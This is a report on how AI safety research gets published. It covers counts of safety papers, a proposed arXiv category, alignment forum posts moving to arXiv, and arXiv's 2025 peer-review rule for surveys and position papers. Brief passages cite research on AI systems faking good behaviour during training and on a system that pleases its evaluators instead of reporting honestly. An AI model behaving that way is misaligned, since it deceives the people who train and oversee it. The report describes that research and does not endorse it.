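The mixed group is small, and the scoring method makes that result more convincing. A single ethics keyword is enough to make a paper full of safety terms count as mixed, so the method should, if anything, overstate the overlap between safety and ethics. But two papers on the same problem can use different words for it, so the division in subject matter may be smaller than the division in vocabulary that the score measures.

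*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), the largest recent count, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025. The models sorted each paper, by its title and abstract, into one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. Silva and Oduro defined safety as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. By this definition, 2,182 papers were about safety. Their share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, by which time safety had overtaken ethics.

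A separate count covers papers from three of the main machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, into 2026. It also used a language model to identify safety papers from their titles and abstracts, and found 2,328 among 55,794 papers. Safety papers made up 0.7% of the total in 2020 and 6.1% in 2025, close to Silva and Oduro's figures, and 8.3% at the two conferences held by the summer of 2026.

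The agreement between the two counts makes the trend more credible, but they share a method and probably its faults. One possible fault is that Silva and Oduro count interpretability as safety when it concerns highly capable systems, but as reliability and explanation when it concerns narrower ones. A researcher who studied image classifiers in 2020 and large language models in 2025, with much the same aims, could therefore have moved from one class to the other. Some of the growth in safety research may reflect the increasing capability of the models people study, but this seems unlikely to explain a more than tenfold rise.

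Neither count can be applied directly to arXiv. Conferences leave out reports, many workshop papers and everything that reviewers rejected, and they publish little from some parts of the field. Of the 2,328 safety papers at the three machine learning conferences, 657 were about interpretability and only 26 about policy and governance. The proportion of policy and governance papers is probably higher on arXiv, which also posts work that no conference has accepted. Since October 2025, however, its computer science section has required position papers to pass peer review first, and many governance papers are position papers. The best statistics omit most of the papers that would be hardest to place in arXiv's taxonomy.

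### How arXiv creates a category

arXiv's classification scheme has grown slowly, in response to the needs of research communities, suggestions from users and moderators, and advice from its scientific board. The addition of applied physics in April 2017 is the best-documented case. Grant (2017) describes it as a rare change for a site known for its consistency. arXiv had been receiving more papers that Jim Entwood, its operations manager, called "too much on the applied side" for existing categories such as optics and materials science. The 14-member scientific advisory board approved a new category, and arXiv gave it a dedicated moderator. The first batch, four days after the announcement, had 23 papers.

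arXiv can also create categories by splitting an existing one. It divided astrophysics into six categories, covering subjects such as cosmology, galaxies and planets, and Discover's *astro-ph Rationalized* welcomed the change because it made the papers easier to access.

arXiv changed its categories fairly often for a couple of years from 2017. Its *Archive of News and Announcements through November 2020* lists new sections for electrical engineering and economics in September 2017, and two more economics categories in July 2018. In June 2019 arXiv moved systems and control from computer science to electrical engineering and merged two numerical analysis categories, one in computer science and one in mathematics. Piloting the merger took the moderators of both categories two months of extra work. The old computer science codes for systems and control and numerical analysis still exist as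 the two aliases in the computer science section's list of 40. Because categories are harder to remove than to add, arXiv has a reason to be careful about adding them.

In 2023, advisory councils replaced the arXiv board that had approved the applied physics category. Under the guidelines in force since July 2026, the science council advises on expansion into new fields, but the guidelines include no procedure for adding a category within an existing section. A proposal for an AI safety category would probably start with the computer science committee, and would need willing moderators and the support of arXiv's chief executive.

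There seems to be no public proposal for a separate AI safety category on arXiv. According to UKSG, arXiv expects independence from Cornell to help it expand its subject coverage, but this more likely means adding fields it does not serve at all than adding a new computer science category.

### Whether safety should have one

A separate safety category would receive enough papers to sustain it. If safety had made up the same share of arXiv's computer science papers in 2025 as it did of the conference papers Silva and Oduro examined, the computer science section would have received about 8,800 safety papers, or 35 each working day. The real share is surely lower, because the section also covers databases, networks and many other subjects where safety papers are rare. Even a quarter of that figure would be about nine a day.

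Readers would gain the most from a dedicated safety category. They could follow one mailing instead of five, and newcomers would have an obvious place to start. People have already put considerable effort into substitutes. Besides the database that Claude compiled, a free website collects new arXiv papers daily and uses a language model to identify those about safety. It sorts them using ten areas, such as interpretability, AI control and governance, and 52 finer tags. Its builder acknowledges that it includes some irrelevant papers and misses some relevant ones. A category in which authors labelled their own papers and moderators checked the labels would probably be more accurate, and it would let researchers count safety papers without first having to search for them.

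People who write conceptual and governance papers would also benefit, because their work would go to moderators who had volunteered to read such papers. A moderator who knew the literature could tell a substantive research agenda from an opinion piece without needing an experiment or a theorem as evidence of research. arXiv's rules on what counts as research would stay the same, but moderators might well apply them differently in doubtful cases.

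Applied physics is a weaker precedent than it looks, however, because arXiv created that category for papers that did not fit anywhere, and most safety papers fit in several places. An interpretability paper fits in cs.LG, where the people most able to use or criticise it will see it. Many safety researchers want to influence how other people build AI systems, and they would lose some of that influence if those people came to see safety as a separate list they need not read. Cross-lists would solve much of this problem if authors used them and the cs.LG moderators left them in place.

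Another risk is that a safety category would become a place to put weak papers. In Baez's view, arXiv usually keeps its more important categories clean by using general physics this way. A safety category would have its own moderators and would not start out with that purpose. But a cs.LG moderator who did not want to argue over a speculative paper about future AI could easily send it there, and if that happened often, serious authors would begin to avoid the category.

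arXiv would have to say what safety is, which may be the hardest part. Silva and Oduro call the definition a design choice and argue that the prevailing one has consequences for whose injuries count. On this view, research that treats a loss of control over AI as a safety problem and racial discrimination by AI as a problem of bias has already decided which of the two is a catastrophe. Of Silva and Oduro's 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none made it central. The models saw only titles and abstracts, so some papers may discuss race further on, but it is plainly not a main concern of the field as Silva and Oduro defined it.

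An official category with a similar definition would give that boundary arXiv's authority, and moderators would have to enforce it every day. A broader category would include fairness and privacy, which already have a place in cs.LG and cs.CY, and would no longer give safety researchers the short list they wanted. There have also been calls for a narrower boundary. One reader of the Claude database wanted it to separate research on making present models behave from research meant to hold for an AI far more capable than people, arguing that success at the first does not guarantee success at the second.

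Many authors might not use the category. At the three machine learning conferences, five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a known connection to a safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of 954 did. Most of the growth now comes from people outside self-identified AI safety organisations. A university researcher who studies jailbreaks may see the work as security or language processing and file it there. Moderators could move or cross-list such papers, but they would have to search arXiv's busiest categories to find them.

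The arguments against a separate safety category seem stronger for experimental papers. They already fit existing categories and get quick decisions, and filters outside arXiv can help readers find them. The case for a category is better for conceptual and governance papers, which fit existing categories least well and, in cs.CY, wait longest. arXiv could help these papers without creating a category by mentioning AI safety in the descriptions of cs.AI and cs.CY, as the description of cs.LG already mentions fairness and robustness, and by recruiting a moderator or two who know the subject. An author could then cite the taxonomy in an appeal, and arXiv would not have to decide where safety ends and ethics begins.

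## 2022 to 2024: the case for moving alignment posts from forums to arXiv

Much early alignment research was not on arXiv. Its authors published on LessWrong, a discussion site with many readers interested in AI, and on the AI Alignment Forum, which the LessWrong team launched in 2018. By 2021 several hundred researchers had contributed about two thousand posts to the Alignment Forum, according to its Q&A page *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* An early bibliography of AI safety research listed 358 web items, of which 161 were posts on these two sites or the related Effective Altruism Forum. Its compilers chose web items fairly haphazardly, so the share is only a rough guide.

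The forum's founders thought immediate publication, reader votes and easy linking would suit a young field better than journals or conferences. They also wanted the site to be the field's archive. In August 2022, the LessWrong user JanB argued that some alignment posts should also be on arXiv.

### Getting onto the Alignment Forum

Anyone can read the Alignment Forum, but only its 50 to 100 members can post there without review. Members can also promote other people's posts from LessWrong. Working on alignment professionally does not guarantee membership. The administrators are likely to offer it only after several existing members become excited about a person's work.

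*The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* is a complaint by a doctoral student in interpretability who applied for membership twice in 2020 and never heard back. The student had co-written a post that a member published, but could not reply to comments on it, and had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference than to join the forum. An administrator explained that the forum did not respond to applications and that a member was more like a conference organiser than an author. The administrators had considered the student and decided against admission, though they conceded that they might have a blind spot about interpretability.

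Since August 2021, non-members have been able to submit posts directly to the AI Alignment Forum. They get a decision within three days and at least one sentence of explanation if the post is rejected, according to the notice *Note! This is how submissions work for non-members of the AI Alignment Forum*. The post appears on LessWrong while it awaits a decision and stays there whatever the outcome. The administrator had argued against a hidden queue because an author might spend dozens of hours on a post before learning whether anyone would see it, which is the same risk arXiv authors take.

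LessWrong moderators screen first posts from new users and send standard reasons when they reject them, as *[New] Rejected Content Section* describes. One current reason is that new users who mostly link to papers on open repositories have usually been posting crank or AI-generated work. A newcomer whose paper is on a preprint server may therefore still have trouble getting it onto the forums.

### The argument for arXiv

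JanB mainly wanted alignment research to reach more people. Papers on arXiv appear in Google Scholar and in newsletters that pick out new papers. They also accumulate visible citations, which attract more readers. JanB hoped some of these readers would build on the work or give feedback from outside the alignment community. An arXiv paper would also establish who had an idea first, and machine learning researchers could cite it with less embarrassment than a forum post.

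In the comments, a former research consultant supported the point about search, saying that when summarising evidence for governments and companies, they had almost always left out anything not listed on Google Scholar or in a publication repository. Another reader wanted to share alignment work with colleagues without seeming to belong to a "somewhat weird group".

Authors can already cite forum posts. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), an arXiv report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, cites posts by their web addresses. The forums could also make their posts easier to find. *Citability of Lesswrong and the Alignment Forum*, a post from January 2023, asked for a tool that would generate citations. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda replied that this would be easy to build but that getting posts into Google Scholar would be much more useful. The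 writer Gwern Branwen then listed the HTML tags that had got his own website indexed. In *Sayhan Yalvacer's Shortform*, Yalvacer later complained that the forums still had no citation tool and thought this partly explained why policy reports ignored their research. Adding the tags would remove some of arXiv's advantage in search but would not make a forum post look more respectable.

JanB thought that most LessWrong posts should stay on the site and that arXiv was most useful for work meant to reach readers beyond it.

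### The posts on JanB's list

Several of JanB's examples were already on arXiv. They included papers on truthful AI by Owain Evans and others, and a report from Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, on training a model against deliberately difficult inputs. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) was also among them, but it reached arXiv more than a year after he first published it.

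JanB also named five works that were not on arXiv. Ajeya Cotra's report on AI timelines estimates when AI might transform the economy, and Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* sets out the case for worrying about advanced AI. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, from the Alignment Research Center, is about how to train an AI system to report honestly what it knows when people cannot check. JanB had not read it but guessed from its title that it might belong on arXiv. The other two reported experiments.

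| Work missing from arXiv in August 2022 | Kind | On arXiv by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grokking post by Nanda and Tom Lieberum | Experiment | Yes, from January 2023 |
| Comparison of people and language models at predicting text | Experiment | Yes, from December 2022 |
| Cotra's timelines report | Forecast | Apparently not |
| Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* | Argument | Apparently not |
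| *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* | Problem statement | Apparently not |

Both experimental works are now on arXiv, but the other three apparently are not. There is no sign that arXiv refused those three. Their authors may never have submitted them, perhaps because they had little to gain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still treats Cotra's framework as the most rigorous of its kind, and the Alignment Forum still recommends Ngo's series to beginners. *Rift* (2026), a paper on detecting deception in language models, cites *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* as a technical report. Well-known reports can evidently reach readers without arXiv. JanB's argument applies more strongly to posts by unknown authors, which are less likely to find readers by reputation.

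One reader of JanB's post found *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* "a bit rambly" and wondered whether something much better would replace it within two years. Nearly four years later, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) gave the problem a precise formal definition in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They used causal diagrams to define what it means for a system to be honest about things its developers cannot observe. They proved that no training strategy that relies only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. A system that gives the answers its evaluators would accept can earn the same reward in training as an honest one. The paper is on arXiv, and its definitions and theorem make it much easier to recognise as research than an informal statement of the same problem.

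### What a conversion costs

JanB wrote that submitting a post to arXiv could sometimes take less than an hour if it already looked like a paper. When a critic quoted the estimate without the condition, JanB pointed to the condition and replied that such cases "aren't vanishingly rare" among posts worth putting on arXiv. The mathematician David Holmes, who had 28 papers on arXiv, said that a submission usually took him under 15 minutes. But he had never submitted to the computer science section, and his figure excludes the time it takes to write a paper.

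David Manheim, an alignment researcher who had converted several posts into papers, gave more realistic figures. One paper classified the ways a measure stops being useful once people aim for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Scott Garrabrant had written the original post, and he, Manheim and their helpers spent about another hundred hours turning it into a paper. The paper received 7 citations in its first year and about 50 more by the time of the discussion. Manheim thought the exposure had been well worth the work.

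Issa Rice kept a log while converting a post into a paper. The post was about why people work on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what an ideal agent would do. Writing the post had taken perhaps 20 hours, and converting it took 89. Manheim, the co-author, spent another 20 to 60 hours. Manheim thought that the extra text, figures and citations had improved the work, but that the more scholarly style and struggling with page margins had not. Most of the time therefore went into writing a better paper, which no export tool could do. The LessWrong team had nearly finished a tool for turning posts into academic-looking PDFs before shelving it.

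Some people in the field think that even useful rewriting takes too long. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that someone who expects AI to take off within two years may feel there is no time to stand around writing. In *Publish or perish*, a 2023 forum debate, one participant answered this concern by arguing that authors can easily mistake their work for progress when it duplicates research they have never heard of, which reviewers would quickly point out. Another suggested arXiv as a compromise, since it offers the style and citability of a paper without the delay of peer review.

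### Readers and discussion

One commenter doubted that arXiv would help with anything but status, because searches for AI safety topics already returned the forums first and web pages were more convenient to read than PDFs. In a similar debate, someone guessed that a careful forum post gets about ten times as many readers as an academic paper that took the same effort. Neither offered data. Both may be right about readers who already follow AI safety, but JanB was trying to reach people who don't.

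arXiv also has no comment section. On Nanda's grokking post, one reader argued in detail that the effect he had studied was an artefact of the training algorithm, and later added a correction explaining why the argument failed. arXiv has nowhere to put an exchange like that. But authors do not have to choose, because the original post and its comments can stay on the forum.

A few readers worried that wider publication could speed up the development of dangerous AI. Another reader thought this risk was negligible for most posts. The risk is a reason to withhold a particular result altogether, but a weak one for keeping a post off arXiv when it is already on a public website.

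### Posts that arXiv refused

Nanda's experience was the most awkward for JanB's argument. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* studied a small model that learns to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. Such a model first memorises its examples and, much later, suddenly starts to get new sums right. Nanda worked out the method that it had learned, which treats each number as an angle and adds the angles using identities such as this one:

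cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

Nanda printed the post to PDF and submitted it to arXiv, which refused it as a "blog post", a type of content it does not accept. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thought formatting was probably a large part of the problem. He added that Thomas Dietterich, now chair of the computer science section, had apparently thought well of the content. Nanda then had the post typeset in LaTeX, the standard software for scientific papers. arXiv refused that version too and gave no reason.

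The work appeared on arXiv in January 2023 as *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, with cs.LG as its primary category. It had new co-authors and substantial revisions, and ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, had accepted it. Formatting may explain the first refusal but is unlikely to explain the second. So much had changed by the third attempt that nobody outside arXiv can tell which change led to its admission.

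Nanda later wrote that the writing, ideas and experiments had become much better, though some of the more interesting speculation ended up in an appendix. He found academic conventions tedious and said his co-author Lawrence Chan did almost all the work of meeting them. He also guessed that less than half of the project's benefit in attracting people to interpretability came from peer review, and that publicity on Twitter mattered much more.

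arXiv also rejected Steven Byrnes's *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), a series of posts about the risks of AI that works like a human brain. Byrnes had hired someone to turn the series into a PDF, which arXiv refused without explanation. He thought it might have had several reasons, such as the single-column layout, the casual tone, the funny pictures and the mixture of subjects with little mathematics. He put the series on OSF, another preprint server, where it is 225 pages long.

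One commenter claimed that arXiv took weeks to decide, had refused AI safety work before and especially disliked independent researchers. Manheim had never met this problem, even though he had posted papers without an affiliation, including one that he now considered "poorly researched garbage". Another of his projects, a long report on modelling AI risk, got through without LaTeX and with screenshots for diagrams. A few anecdotes cannot settle whether arXiv treats independent researchers unfairly, but they do show that neither polish nor quality reliably predicted its decisions. (An independent researcher may also need an endorsement before submitting at all, an obstacle that a governance writer describes in *To publish or not to publish*.)

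### Which posts meet arXiv's standards

Hendrycks suggested that a post probably should not go on arXiv if it took less than about 300 hours of work, and that a researcher's first project usually would not be good enough. His threshold seems too high as a prediction, since Rice and Manheim's paper took about 150 hours. Manheim instead suggested that arXiv would probably not object to an alignment post with more than 25 votes on the Alignment Forum or 100 on LessWrong. But forum readers also vote for clear introductions and promising ideas, and arXiv's rules exclude much of that writing.

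Posts that report experiments with a clear question, a described method and results fit arXiv best, provided the author rewrites them as papers. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), for example, tested people and models on predicting the next piece of a text and found that even small models did better than people. JanB had thought the original post needed only some edits to make its style more scientific.

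Conceptual posts had a reasonable chance of being accepted by arXiv in 2022 if they made a definite contribution, such as the classification in the Goodhart paper or Carlsmith's argument with a probability for each premise. Course-like series, short sketches of ideas and proposals for future work were poor candidates then and still are. Authors can more easily leave those on a forum or post them to a server such as OSF.

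Hendrycks also advised authors to put conceptual work in cs.CY and technical work on deep learning in cs.LG, cs.CL or cs.CV, rather than only in cs.AI. This matches arXiv's category descriptions, but cs.CY has some of the longest waits. Holmes recommended few cross-lists, because moderators of every listed category may examine the paper. With few cross-lists, a safety paper relevant to several fields could lose much of the wider audience that JanB wanted.

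This advice on conceptual writing predates the October 2025 rule that position papers must pass peer review first. Carlsmith's report on power-seeking would probably count as a position paper today, so an author with a similar manuscript can no longer use arXiv to bypass journals. Getting a journal to review such a paper may also be difficult. In an account read on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2025), a co-author reported that their paper on transformative AI was rejected seven times without review before a journal sent it to referees.

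## October 2025: peer review required for surveys and position papers

On 31 October 2025 arXiv announced that its computer science section would consider review articles and position papers only after they had passed peer review and been accepted by a journal or conference. Previously, moderators could admit such papers without peer review. AI safety produces many papers of both kinds. Newcomers depend on surveys because the field's literature is scattered over half a dozen categories, and much writing on AI governance argues for a policy without reporting an experiment.

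### What authors must show

The announcement, *Attention Authors*, applies only to arXiv's computer science section. Authors must include documentation of successful peer review with their submission. Without it, a survey or position paper "will be likely to be rejected", according to arXiv's text as quoted by the technology news site 404 Media. This wording leaves moderators some room for exceptions. The obvious proof is a journal reference with a DOI (the permanent identifier that publishers give an article) or a conference's notice of acceptance. A paper still under review does not qualify.

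Acceptance at a workshop, a smaller meeting attached to a large conference, does not meet the requirement either, because arXiv considers workshop reviewing generally less rigorous than traditional peer review. In a Hacker News discussion started by dw64 (2025), one commenter argued the opposite, saying that experts in a niche organise specialised workshops and review the papers themselves, while big conferences and journals have published a good deal of fraud. This may well be true in AI safety, where the people best able to judge a paper on deceptive AI could be those running a workshop on it. But workshops vary a lot, so if arXiv accepted their reviews, it would have to decide which workshops to trust.

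404 Media points out that some scam journals will publish almost anything for a fee, and that language models have made the problem worse. arXiv keeps the right to decline published work, so acceptance by such a journal does not guarantee that arXiv will host the paper.

If arXiv turns a paper down for lack of peer review, the author can appeal with proof of acceptance once a journal or conference has accepted it. By then the paper may be a year old, and the author has lost the chance to get early feedback.

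### arXiv's reasons

arXiv said that it was receiving hundreds of review articles every month in computer science, and that many were "little more than annotated bibliographies". According to the AI news site The Decoder, arXiv recalled that such papers used to be rare and of high quality, whereas "paper factories" can now produce them easily with language models. It does not have the resources to check quality in depth. It therefore wants journals and conferences to do the filtering for surveys and position papers, leaving its volunteers free for research papers.

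Surveys are also harder to screen than experimental papers, which is a good reason to treat them differently, apart from their number. A moderator who skims the abstract of an experimental paper can usually identify its question, method and result. The value of a survey depends on whether it covers the right papers and describes them accurately, and nobody can judge that from an abstract.

arXiv also said that it had changed its practice and not its policy, since surveys and position papers had never been on its list of accepted content and moderators had let them in at their own discretion. For position papers, the written rules mostly support this. *Policies for specific content types*, as it stood in January 2026, puts opinion pieces among the content that arXiv typically refuses. Survey articles, however, appear neither there nor among the accepted types. The same page even accepts books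 and book chapters that offer "current reviews that are of interest to professional researchers", so arXiv had no written objection to surveys as such.

Moderators did not object to surveys in general either. In a discussion published by AIhub (2020), a speaker involved in arXiv's moderation said they tried to filter out "very poorly done reviews", which implies that decent ones were accepted. Under Shieber's personal rules for cs.CL, an exhaustive survey counted as a proper scholarly article. In practice, the rule was new for an author who could have posted a survey in September 2025 but could not in November.

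The old discretionary approach was also unfair. According to 404 Media, arXiv had accepted surveys when they were of academic interest and came from a known researcher. Under the new rule, an unknown author with a journal acceptance can offer the same proof as a famous one, though the famous author may get accepted more easily.

### How two researchers tested the rule

arXiv did not publish data to back up its claim about AI-written surveys. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, tried to fill the gap. They sampled 138,244 papers posted between 2020 and 2025 in the ten most common computer science categories, taking up to 500 a month from each. A second sample of 124,461 papers let them compare computer science with physics, mathematics and statistics.

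Elazar and Antoniak used Gemma 2, an open language model from Google, to find the papers that the rule covers. They gave it titles and abstracts and asked it to separate surveys and position papers, treated as one class, from everything else. A contact at arXiv had told them that arXiv's first filter also uses only the title and abstract, and that a human moderator then decides on the flagged papers. Mentioning new results in the abstract may therefore help a paper avoid being flagged.

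They checked the model against papers that two of them had labelled by hand. On 140 test papers its precision, the share of flagged papers that really belonged to the class, was 92.9%. Its recall, the share of papers in the class that it found, was 91.2%. The usual way to combine the two is the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

This gives a score of 92.0%, which is good evidence that the model recognises surveys but weaker evidence that it recognises position papers, such as an argument about AI governance. Elazar and Antoniak chose the papers for labelling by searching for words such as "survey" and "overview" and, for contrast, "dataset" and "results". None of the search words was specific to position papers.

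They then used two methods to estimate how much of the text was AI-written. The first, called Alpha, looks at a whole group of papers and never judges a single one. It relies on the fact that language models and people use adjectives at different rates. In simplified form, it treats the adjectives in the group as a mixture:

frequency in the group = (1 − α) × frequency in human text + α × frequency in AI text

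The value of α that best fits the data is the estimated AI-written share. The other method is Pangram, a commercial detector that classifies each text separately. Elazar and Antoniak ran it on only 100 papers a month from each field to save money.

Papers from 2020 to 2022 provided a check, since almost all of them predate ChatGPT. Pangram flagged none of them. Alpha wrongly put the AI-written share at 13.1% for surveys and position papers and 1.9% for other papers. Perhaps surveys had always used some of the adjectives that language models favour. Elazar and Antoniak corrected for these false positives with a standard formula from medical testing:

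corrected share = (measured share − false positive rate) ÷ (1 − false positive rate)

For example, if the measured share among surveys and position papers were 30%, the corrected share would be (0.30 − 0.131) ÷ 0.869, or about 19%. The correction assumes that the detector still makes the same mistakes on newer papers.

The table gives their estimates for computer science.

| Method and year | Surveys and position papers | Other papers |
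|---|---|---|
| Alpha, 2023 | 12.9% | 6.2% |
| Alpha, 2025 | 28.2% | 18.9% |
| Pangram, 2023 | 7.4% | 2.7% |
| Pangram, 2025 | 43.3% | 23.3% |

Both methods support arXiv's claim that AI-written text is more common in surveys and position papers. The size of the gap is less certain because Pangram's 2025 sample had 1,200 computer science papers, of which probably only about a hundred were surveys or position papers.

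These figures also describe only abstracts, and some people use a language model for little besides the abstract. When Elazar and Antoniak ran Pangram on the full texts of 430 papers with flagged abstracts, it flagged only 57.9% of them. Based on full texts, the shares for 2025 fall to about 26% for surveys and position papers and 16% for the rest. Neither method can distinguish a paper that a model wrote from one whose author used a model to improve their English.

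### Most AI-written papers are research papers

Elazar and Antoniak estimated that arXiv posted 12,133 surveys and position papers in computer science in 2025, and 141,775 other papers. They calculated from Pangram's results that 4,783 of the surveys and position papers were AI-written, as were 26,801 of the other papers, nearly six times as many.

The paper's totals do not quite match its rates. The total of 4,783 is 39.4% of 12,133, but the paper reports 43.3%, and the total of 26,801 is 18.9% of 141,775, but the paper reports 23.3%. Applying the reported rates would give about 5,250 and 33,000. The comparison would barely change, with a ratio of 6.3 to one instead of 5.6. The totals from Alpha do match its rates and give a ratio of 7.8 to one.

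Elazar and Antoniak conclude that the rule "makes little sense" if the goal is to save moderators' time, and remark that on raw counts arXiv would do better to ban research papers instead. That conclusion is stronger than their numbers support. arXiv exists to share research papers, so it can't refuse them as a class. The peer review requirement covers about 8% of its computer science papers and about 15% of the AI-written ones, which is a reasonable tradeoff if moderators also find surveys slow to judge.

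The data also leave out submissions that arXiv refused, which Elazar and Antoniak requested but did not receive. If moderators were already rejecting many AI-written surveys, counting only posted papers underestimates their workload.

Elazar and Antoniak's criticism is stronger as a point about the future. The rule does not cover roughly 85% of the papers they estimate to be AI-written, and it is based on the assumption that surveys are much easier to generate than research. They doubt that this will last, because AI systems are getting better at carrying out whole research projects. They would rather arXiv monitor AI use openly and tell authors in every field what kinds of help are acceptable.

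### What happens to computers and society

The rule affects some categories far more than others. The next table shows the results for the categories that matter most to safety researchers, with computer vision (cs.CV) for comparison.

| Category | Surveys and position papers | AI-written papers |
|---|---|---|
| cs.CY (computers and society) | 49.2% | 20.2% |
| cs.HC (human-computer interaction) | 23.3% | 11.3% |
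| cs.AI (artificial intelligence) | 15.8% | 13.0% |
| cs.CR (cryptography and security) | 15.2% | 13.8% |
| cs.CL (computation and language) | 9.4% | 8.8% |
| cs.LG (machine learning) | 5.7% | 9.9% |
| cs.CV (computer vision) | 2.4% | 7.0% |

cs.CY has both the most surveys and position papers and the most AI-written text. Across all ten categories, Elazar and Antoniak report a correlation of 0.886 between the two columns, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Much of that comes from cs.CY alone. Without it, the correlation among the other nine falls to about 0.65.

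Critics warn that arXiv could censor nearly half of all cs.CY papers. According to The Decoder, arXiv said that research papers on the social effects of technology were unaffected. Both statements can be true if a large part of cs.CY falls outside arXiv's definition of research, so the disagreement is about that definition.

A study that interviews 50 office workers about a new chatbot is clearly research, and an essay urging governments to license AI developers is clearly a position paper. A paper that compares twenty national AI strategies and then argues for a better one is harder to classify. Elazar and Antoniak note that interdisciplinary papers often argue for a view, review the literature and present evidence all at once. They say their own labels reflect what a typical computer scientist would call a review, and they expect many arXiv moderators to see things the same way.

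Half is still best read as an upper limit, because it assumes that moderators would classify papers as Gemma 2 did and that none of these papers could pass peer review. Some had probably passed it before they were posted, and others will appear on arXiv after a delay. The model's definition may also be broader than arXiv's. It identified about 1,000 surveys and position papers a month in 2025, while arXiv spoke of hundreds of review articles. The figures are not quite comparable, because arXiv's excludes position papers and counts submissions.

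If the rule removed only a quarter of cs.CY papers, that would still be a larger share than any of the other nine categories would lose if all their survey and position papers disappeared. Most AI governance papers belong in cs.CY, where authors already wait longest.

### The "Safety Research" figure

Elazar and Antoniak also sorted the papers by topic, using labels from OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly work. "Safety Research" had the highest share of surveys and position papers, at 59.7%. Health informatics was second at 45.5%, and education had 33.8%.

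The label does not mean AI safety, so this does not show that arXiv's rule covers three in five AI safety papers. OpenAlex uses the label to classify all scholarship, alongside headings such as "Ocean Engineering" and "Sociology and Political Science". In a sample of computer science papers, it probably covers a mixture of AI ethics, AI risk and the safety of machines and workplaces. Elazar and Antoniak do not break it down, but they warn that many papers under "Health Informatics" are about education and related social topics, not health care.

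The labels have other weaknesses. OpenAlex had records for 82% of the papers overall but only 65.8% of those from 2025, the year with the most AI safety research. One of the researchers checked the topics of 20 papers by hand and found two wrong.

The category figures are a better guide. The rule affects about one paper in eighteen in cs.LG, and an interpretability experiment there is plainly research anyway. A governance paper in cs.CY has closer to even odds of falling into the class Elazar and Antoniak measured. The share for AI safety as a whole must lie between these two figures.

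### When journals will not review the argument

Growiec (2025), a professor of economics, suggests in *Publishing academic papers on transformative AI is a nightmare* that competent position papers often have difficulty getting referees to consider them. If so, arXiv's rule is not a mild one. He published his account three days after arXiv's announcement but was not writing about the rule.

He and Klaus Prettner had written *The Economics of p(doom)*. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. They find that in most circumstances even a very small probability of extinction justifies spending more on preventing it. Growiec says that audiences at several conferences and seminars received the paper well. Seven journals then desk-rejected it, meaning their editors turned it down without sending it to referees. One was *Futures*, a futures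 studies journal, whose editors found the results "of potential interest" but outside the journal's scope.

An eighth journal did send the paper to referees, and rejected it on their advice. Both referees complained that the probabilities of doom had no empirical support. Growiec replied that nobody can measure how often humanity goes extinct after losing control of AI, and that the main argument does not depend on any particular probability. This is a fair answer, because if a conclusion holds for nearly every plausible probability, it matters much less that the paper's probabilities are guesses.

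One referee also found the definitions of alignment and corrigibility (an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down) too abstract, with no practical way to apply them. Growiec answered that there is no such way yet because nobody has solved alignment. He was most scornful of the objection that an AI takeover might be reversible, but that objection deserves more credit. The chance that people could regain control would change the expected loss from a takeover, and an economic model could include it.

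Growiec partly blames journals' preference for empirical work, which in this field describes AI models that are out of date by the time the paper appears. He also suspects that the idea of extinction frightens editors. They may also see little to gain from publishing a prediction of extinction, since nobody would be alive to cite it if it came true. The preference for empirical work is plausible, but the point about fear is speculation. A reader suggested that editors' funding and politics might matter too.

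This is one author's account of one paper, and stronger papers may do better. A commenter on the post had got about ten papers on transformative AI through peer review, after many rejections. Even then the process was slow, and arXiv used to let researchers share such work in the meantime.

Growiec and Prettner's paper might escape arXiv's rule, since it is a theoretical analysis and arXiv has a separate economics section. A similar argument without a formal model, filed in cs.CY, would face more difficulty. A journal can desk-reject a paper as out of scope without judging its quality, but an author with seven such rejections still lacks the peer review arXiv requires, just like an author whom referees have found incompetent. Growiec defends peer review as the best way to keep such a debate rigorous, and ranks posting on arXiv without review below it. He worried that if journals kept refusing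 such papers, the debate would take place only in blog posts, videos and "(at best) arXiv papers", but arXiv had just stopped accepting many computer science position papers without peer review.

### Position-paper tracks

Position papers can also get peer review at conferences such as NeurIPS, which has a separate track for them with its own reviewers. The track is part of the main conference, so acceptance there should satisfy arXiv, but acceptance at a workshop would not. The track's reviewers also expect an argument and are less likely to reject a paper for having no experiment, which was the complaint Growiec received from journals.

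However, authors can no longer post a position paper on arXiv in the same week they submit it to a conference, because the arXiv version has to wait for the conference's decision. Someone who misses the yearly deadline may wait many months just to submit. The delay is a handicap for a paper about a bill that a parliament is already debating. A machine learning conference is also an odd place for an argument about, say, insurance or international treaties.

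AI-written papers have also reached these tracks. In 2026 NeurIPS organisers used a detection model to enforce their policy on AI use and desk-rejected 178 submissions to the position-paper track (18.4%). They requested evidence of substantial human engagement for another 123 (12.7%). Those percentages imply about 970 submissions, of which nearly a third were rejected or queried.

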